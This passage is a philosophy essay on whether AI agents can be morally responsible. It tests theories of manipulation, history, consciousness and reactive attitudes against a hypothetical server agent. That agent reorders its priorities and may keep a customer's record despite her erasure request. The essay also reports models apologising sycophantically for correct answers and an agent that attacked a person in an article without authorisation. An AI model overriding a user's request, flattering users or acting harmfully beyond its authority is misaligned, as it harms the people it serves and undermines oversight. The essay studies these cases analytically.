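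If Mele is right, no test of the server agent's present states could show that it is responsible, because an agent with the wrong history could give the same results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* compares responsibility, on this view, to sunburn, since a burn that looks exactly like sunburn is not sunburn unless the sun caused it.

Frankfurt, by contrast, wrote that someone given an entirely new character by a manipulator may still be responsible for what he then does, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway. Watson thought a person's history at least complicates blame. He discussed Robert Harris, who callously murdered two boys after a life dominated by abuse, cruelty and prison. Many people who learn about that life are unsure how to blame Harris, even though it doesn't show that he couldn't control himself.

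Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue that nobody would be responsible if earlier causes determined everything people do. He imagines four versions of a murder by a man called Plum. In the first, scientists control Plum's thoughts from moment to moment by stimulating his brain. In the second, they program him at the start of his life and then leave him alone. In the third, a harsh upbringing indoctrinates him. In the fourth, he grows up normally, but in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that no case is relevantly different from the next, so if Plum isn't responsible when scientists control his brain, he isn't responsible when he grows up normally either.

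A language model can be in more than one of Plum's positions. When Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in a model's activations, he did roughly what the scientists do when they stimulate Plum's brain. A developer who trains a model and then releases it is more like the scientists who program Plum and leave him alone. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible under direct control, because the mechanism isn't his own, but can be responsible if the scientists designed him only at the start of his life. On this view, post-training wouldn't excuse the server agent, but someone altering its activations at half past two would.

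Fischer's distinction seems right about direct control, but it may be too generous to designers. *Selective Hard Compatibilism* describes an argument that covert control can leave someone's rational capacities intact while governing how he uses them. A developer could, for example, train an agent that follows every argument about customers' privacy but always settles close cases in the developer's favour. The agent would respond to reasons well enough to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza, and nobody would have interfered with it since its release.

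### Can engineers build a responsible robot?

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply Mele's view to machines. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. This avoids the usual reply that future robots will have whatever today's robots lack. They argue that the robot would still not be responsible, because engineers gave it its character.

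Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's account of compelled attitudes. An attitude is compelled if the person can't shed it, or even bring about conditions in which she could, and she didn't arrange this herself. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with such values already in place. The devil doesn't override any earlier values, since the agent didn't exist before, but Mele still counts the new ones as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. A robot may learn a great deal, but it won't do anything, including learn, unless it starts with some objective, such as a reward to maximise. It can't shed that objective, which guides everything it learns, so they conclude that it isn't responsible for the actions that result.

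Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, defend the same conclusion. They also reject some philosophers' suggestion that a person and a machine working together might form a single responsible agent, with the machine bearing part of the responsibility. They argue that if a machine isn't a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either.

The obvious objection is that people also get their characters from genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that responsibility depends on how an agent gets its values. They imagine a tyrannical soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, questions everything he has stood for and becomes a peace activist. They think a robot could not shed the values its engineers gave it the way he shed the values he was raised with.

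But the son probably never shed his aversion to pain or his attachment to other people, which he didn't choose and which may be why the killing began to trouble him. No engineer installed them, but that doesn't set him apart from the robot, because Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion doesn't need an agent as its source. If starting values that can't be shed excuse the robot, they seem to excuse the son too. Hakli and Mäkelä could require only that an agent be able to shed enough of its values, but responsibility would then depend on how much the agent could revise, not on whether someone had built it.

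Their description also fits the server agent less well than it fits a robot that maximises a reward, because the agent has trained tendencies that can conflict rather than a single objective. But the agent can't change its own weights, so it may be unable to lose the tendency that made it put data first. An agent that could arrange its own retraining would have more freedom in this respect.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply to the objection that designers, not machines, are the true source of what machines do. They point out that philosophers such as Pereboom raise the same objection about people, so it gives no special reason to exempt machines from responsibility. They think responsibility requires only modest autonomy, and that some machines have it because designers don't fully control those machines' decisions. Their example is systems produced by evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly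 vary a set of programs and keep the most successful.

The comparison with people is fair, but a decision isn't the machine's own just because its designer didn't fully control it. A gambler doesn't control how dice fall, but that doesn't mean the dice decide. Developers also have far more control over a model than parents have over a child, because they can train many versions, keep the one they like best, and retrain it if it disappoints them. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for more than we hold parents responsible for, but a weaker reason to think that the model can't be responsible for anything.

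### Whose goals are they?

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* considers what designers want from a system as well as how they shape it. One of her examples is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed and set itself smaller goals, but its caution makes sense only because the designers want people to seek help. Popa allows that such a system has a minimal kind of agency, but she argues that its goals belong to the people who research, design and approve it, so the system can't be morally responsible.

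Popa's view offers an answer to what Andreas Matthias (2004) called the "responsibility gap". Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a machine has learned to do, because nobody could have predicted or controlled it. Popa replies that even when we can't trace a machine's calculations, we can ask what it was for and which other values it should have respected. If a toy robot learns to entertain a child by racing round the flat, and then runs into him and injures him, its makers should have made sure that it would entertain him without endangering him.

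This is sensible advice about where to look for human responsibility, but it doesn't show that the goals belong only to the designers. A couple might have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm. If she grows up wanting to run it, that goal is hers as well as theirs. Popa could answer that the daughter was able to want something else, whereas the monitoring program wasn't. But that answer would need further argument in the case of the server agent, which is supposed to have assessed its goals. Blaming the designers also doesn't mean that the agent is innocent. A father who trains his son to steal is to blame for the thefts, and the son may be too.

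### Revising what one was given

If the ability to revise one's values matters for moral responsibility, the server agent's new list may be a reason to think it is responsible. "Save money" came from the operator, but perhaps the agent made the list's new order its own by choosing it.

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no such choice could be enough. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking. To be truly responsible for the act, she must therefore be responsible for how she is, which requires that she chose to be that way. But she could only have chosen by using principles she already had. To be responsible for those principles, she must have chosen them too, using still earlier principles, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

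The server agent prioritized data over money because it judged that losing the only copy of a record was worse than paying a larger bill. The standard behind that judgement came from its training. If the agent had examined that standard first, it would have needed another standard to judge it by, which would also have come from its training or from something else the agent hadn't chosen. The random draw can't make the agent responsible either. As Strawson says, it is absurd to suppose that chance factors, for which nobody is responsible, could make someone responsible for how she is.

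The argument applies equally to people. Strawson describes someone who is going to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note when she passes a charity collector on the steps of the shop. It seems to her that what she does next is entirely up to her, and Strawson thinks it would still seem so if she accepted his argument. He says she lacks absolute responsibility, the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that some people could justly suffer for ever in hell. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman replies that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand that we create ourselves, and that this undermines the argument.

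People who blame a technician for ignoring a customer's request usually have in mind a more ordinary kind of responsibility than the kind that would justify hell. For this ordinary kind, revising one's values can matter even though the revision has to start from values one didn't choose. The mercenary judged his father's values against other things he cared about. Beth could not do this, because the brainwashers removed the values she would have used to judge her new ones. An agent that can question each of its priorities against the others has a better claim to call them its own than one whose developers replaced all its priorities at once.

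The server agent's claim would still be weaker than the mercenary's if one developer had selected all its standards together. The mercenary, when he had doubts, could draw on his mother, his friends and the people he fought, none of whom were under his father's control. If the developer had tested the agent until its reflections reliably led to the conclusions the developer wanted, those reflections would do little to make the conclusions the agent's own.

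### Responsibility without feeling

Kenneth Himma (2009) argues that a moral agent has to be conscious. He thinks only a conscious being can deliberate and understand right and wrong. He also thinks it makes no sense to hold something accountable if it isn't conscious, because punishment has to be unpleasant for the one who receives it, and nothing is unpleasant for something that feels nothing. If the server agent isn't conscious, shutting it down for a week wouldn't punish it.

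Carissa Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to "moral zombies", imaginary beings that behave as people do but have no experiences. She argues that people understand what is wrong with hurting someone because they know what it is like to be hurt. An algorithm lacks this knowledge, so it might avoid harming people but couldn't understand why harm matters. She concludes that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

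Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) defend what they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can learn. They consider it a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has a mind. Critics such as Deborah Johnson object that this leaves out the people who designed the system and the society in which it works.

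Floridi and Sanders contradict Himma less than they seem to, because they separate being a moral agent from being morally responsible. They compare an artificial agent to a rescue dog. People praise the dog for finding a survivor but don't consider it morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders suggest changing, isolating or deleting a harmful program. These measures deal with a source of harm without implying that the program deserves them.

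Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller disagree with Himma more directly. They distinguish phenomenal consciousness (having experiences) from access consciousness (having information available for reasoning and guiding action). A driver who injures someone while not attending to the road can still be responsible, because information about speed, signs and pedestrians was available to him and was guiding his driving. They think responsibility requires only this kind of access, which a machine can have. They also cite a 2007 survey in which people attributed agency but no experiences to God, and experiences but no agency to frogs.

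The survey shows that people can think of agency and experience separately, but it doesn't show that responsibility is possible without experience. The driver isn't a clear case of responsibility without experience either, since he is conscious even while his mind wanders. Still, Véliz's claim about understanding looks too strong. People who are born unable to feel pain can learn that it is wrong to hit someone. She could reply that they know fear and grief and can reason from those. But many people who feel pain are indifferent to causing it, so experience alone doesn't provide moral understanding. Anyone defending her claim would have to explain what experience adds to detailed knowledge of what hurts people and a settled concern to avoid hurting them.

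Himma's point about punishment is harder to answer. The customer might judge that an agent without feelings had treated her badly, but it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to deserve to suffer for it. Companies are only a partial counterexample. People blame and fine a company without supposing that it feels anything, but its owners and staff feel the effects of the fine.

### Resentment and excuses

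In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson started from the experience of blaming someone. He observed that if a stranger treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will normally resent it only if he acted out of contempt. He called resentment, gratitude and similar reactions to the good or ill will that people show us "reactive attitudes".

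We give up these attitudes for two kinds of reason. An excuse, such as "he was pushed", shows that the act didn't express ill will. But if the person is a small child or severely deranged, we may stop treating him as someone to resent at all. We then take what Strawson called the "objective attitude" and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Operators usually take this attitude toward their agents. For example, if the server agent keeps the wrong records, the operator rewrites its instructions.

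Battaglia thinks this is the only fitting attitude to a machine. She draws on Stephen Darwall, who holds that moral demands hold between people who recognise each other's authority to make them, and on Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment to defend it. In her view, no machine, however advanced, can recognise others as moral equals or answer blame with a justification or remorse. But if the customer complained, the server agent could produce a justification and change its policy, so Battaglia needs to show that this would only look like an answer to blame.

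Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller discuss a similar objection based on the work of Michael McKenna. McKenna thinks that an act can have moral meaning, somewhat as an utterance has linguistic meaning, and that blaming someone continues a conversation. They reply that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation, so a machine might well hold a moral one too. Their reply is not very convincing, because models can write fluently about remorse whether or not they have any.

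An agent's response to blame means more when the agent can tell fair blame from unfair blame. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistants often apologised for correct answers when a user questioned them. Newer models may do this less, but an apology that a model would have made whether or not it was at fault is no evidence that it can tell the difference. The server agent would be doing better if it rejected blame for a disk failure, accepted blame for ignoring an erasure request it had read, and carried out the next such request when nobody was checking.

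In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin argues that critics ask too much of machines. She says our actual practices of praise and blame cultivate a less demanding kind of agency than philosophers suppose, and that a robot that kept moral rules could have it. This seems true of much everyday blame. A man who stops parking on the pavement after his neighbours complain may not have learned to care about people with pushchairs. But Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller are concerned with blaming someone for what he did and the regard for others it showed, whether or not the blame improves him. A robot that merely kept the rules might show no such regard.

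### Responding to moral reasons

To show regard for others, an agent must respond to moral reasons. Rerunning the night with a second copy of the records would test the server agent on only one such reason. The operator could learn more by telling it that a customer wants her address erased because a violent former partner is looking for her. An agent that understood why customers' data matters should see that protecting her means deleting her record.

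Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared how several language models and a sample of Americans responded to moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than the people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice depending on whether the question asked about doing something or refraining from it. An agent that reverses its decision because of a question's wording is not responding to moral reasons. People also tend to make such errors, and Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard allows for some. But if the server agent often made such reversals in its work, it would be hard to say that it met the standard.

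Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000) described a more direct test, the moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The moral version limits the conversation to morality. Because a judge might identify the machine by its *better* behavior, they also considered a version in which the judge compares how the two behave and says which is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't pick it as less moral more often than they pick the person.

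Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a modified moral Turing test with 299 American adults, who read pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. A person had written one explanation in each pair and GPT-4 had written the other. Before they knew this, participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. After learning that a computer had written one of each pair, they could usually tell which, possibly because its explanations seemed better. GPT-4 therefore did well when people compared quality, but it would have failed a test that required it to pass for a person.

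Neither result shows that GPT-4 could be responsible for anything. It had learned from an enormous amount of human moral writing, so the imitation problem is especially acute for its explanations. Those explanations also concerned other people's conduct. A hypocrite can write an excellent paragraph on honesty, and we detect his hypocrisy by watching what he does when honesty is against his interests. Even a test based on conduct would not settle whether a machine is responsible, because it could behave impeccably and still have a history like Beth's or feel nothing.

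### Who answers for an agent's acts?

Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) later distinguished two things that people may mean by calling someone responsible. They may be attributing an act to her as an expression of what she values, or they may be holding her accountable for it, which means making demands on her and treating blame or sanctions as fair if she doesn't meet them. If a six-year-old hides his sister's shoes out of spite, we can attribute the spiteful act to him, but we don't hold him accountable as we would an adult.

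If the server agent acted on values that it had assessed and could have revised, there is a good case for attributing the cancellation to it. Keeping the customer's record reflects badly on the agent only if it had read her request. To be held accountable, the agent would also have to be able to understand and answer a fair demand, and sanctions would have to matter to it. Moreover, it has no money of its own to compensate her.

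In 2026, humans and companies answered for what agents had done without authorisation. OpenAI answered for its agents' acts before an Australian parliamentary hearing. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in an article, came forward only anonymously. Neither case shows that the agents were not responsible. A parliament needs to hear from someone who can explain what went wrong and fix it, which a company can do whatever the moral status of its software.

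Dividing responsibility among the people involved can be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that philosophers have usually pictured a human being whose act has clear and direct consequences, and that technology complicates this picture. Popa suggests that responsibility for a machine's failures can be collective, and borrows an example from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood. After a car crash, a highway engineer may point to the bad road and a police officer to the reckless driver, and both can be right. Similarly, the server agent's developers may have trained it to equate keeping data with protecting it, and the operator may have failed to pass on the customer's request.

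The customer should therefore take her complaint to the operator, who gave the agent permission to change its priorities and can have the record erased. If it turned out that the agent had read and disregarded her request, she might think badly of the agent too, but the operator should still answer her complaint.
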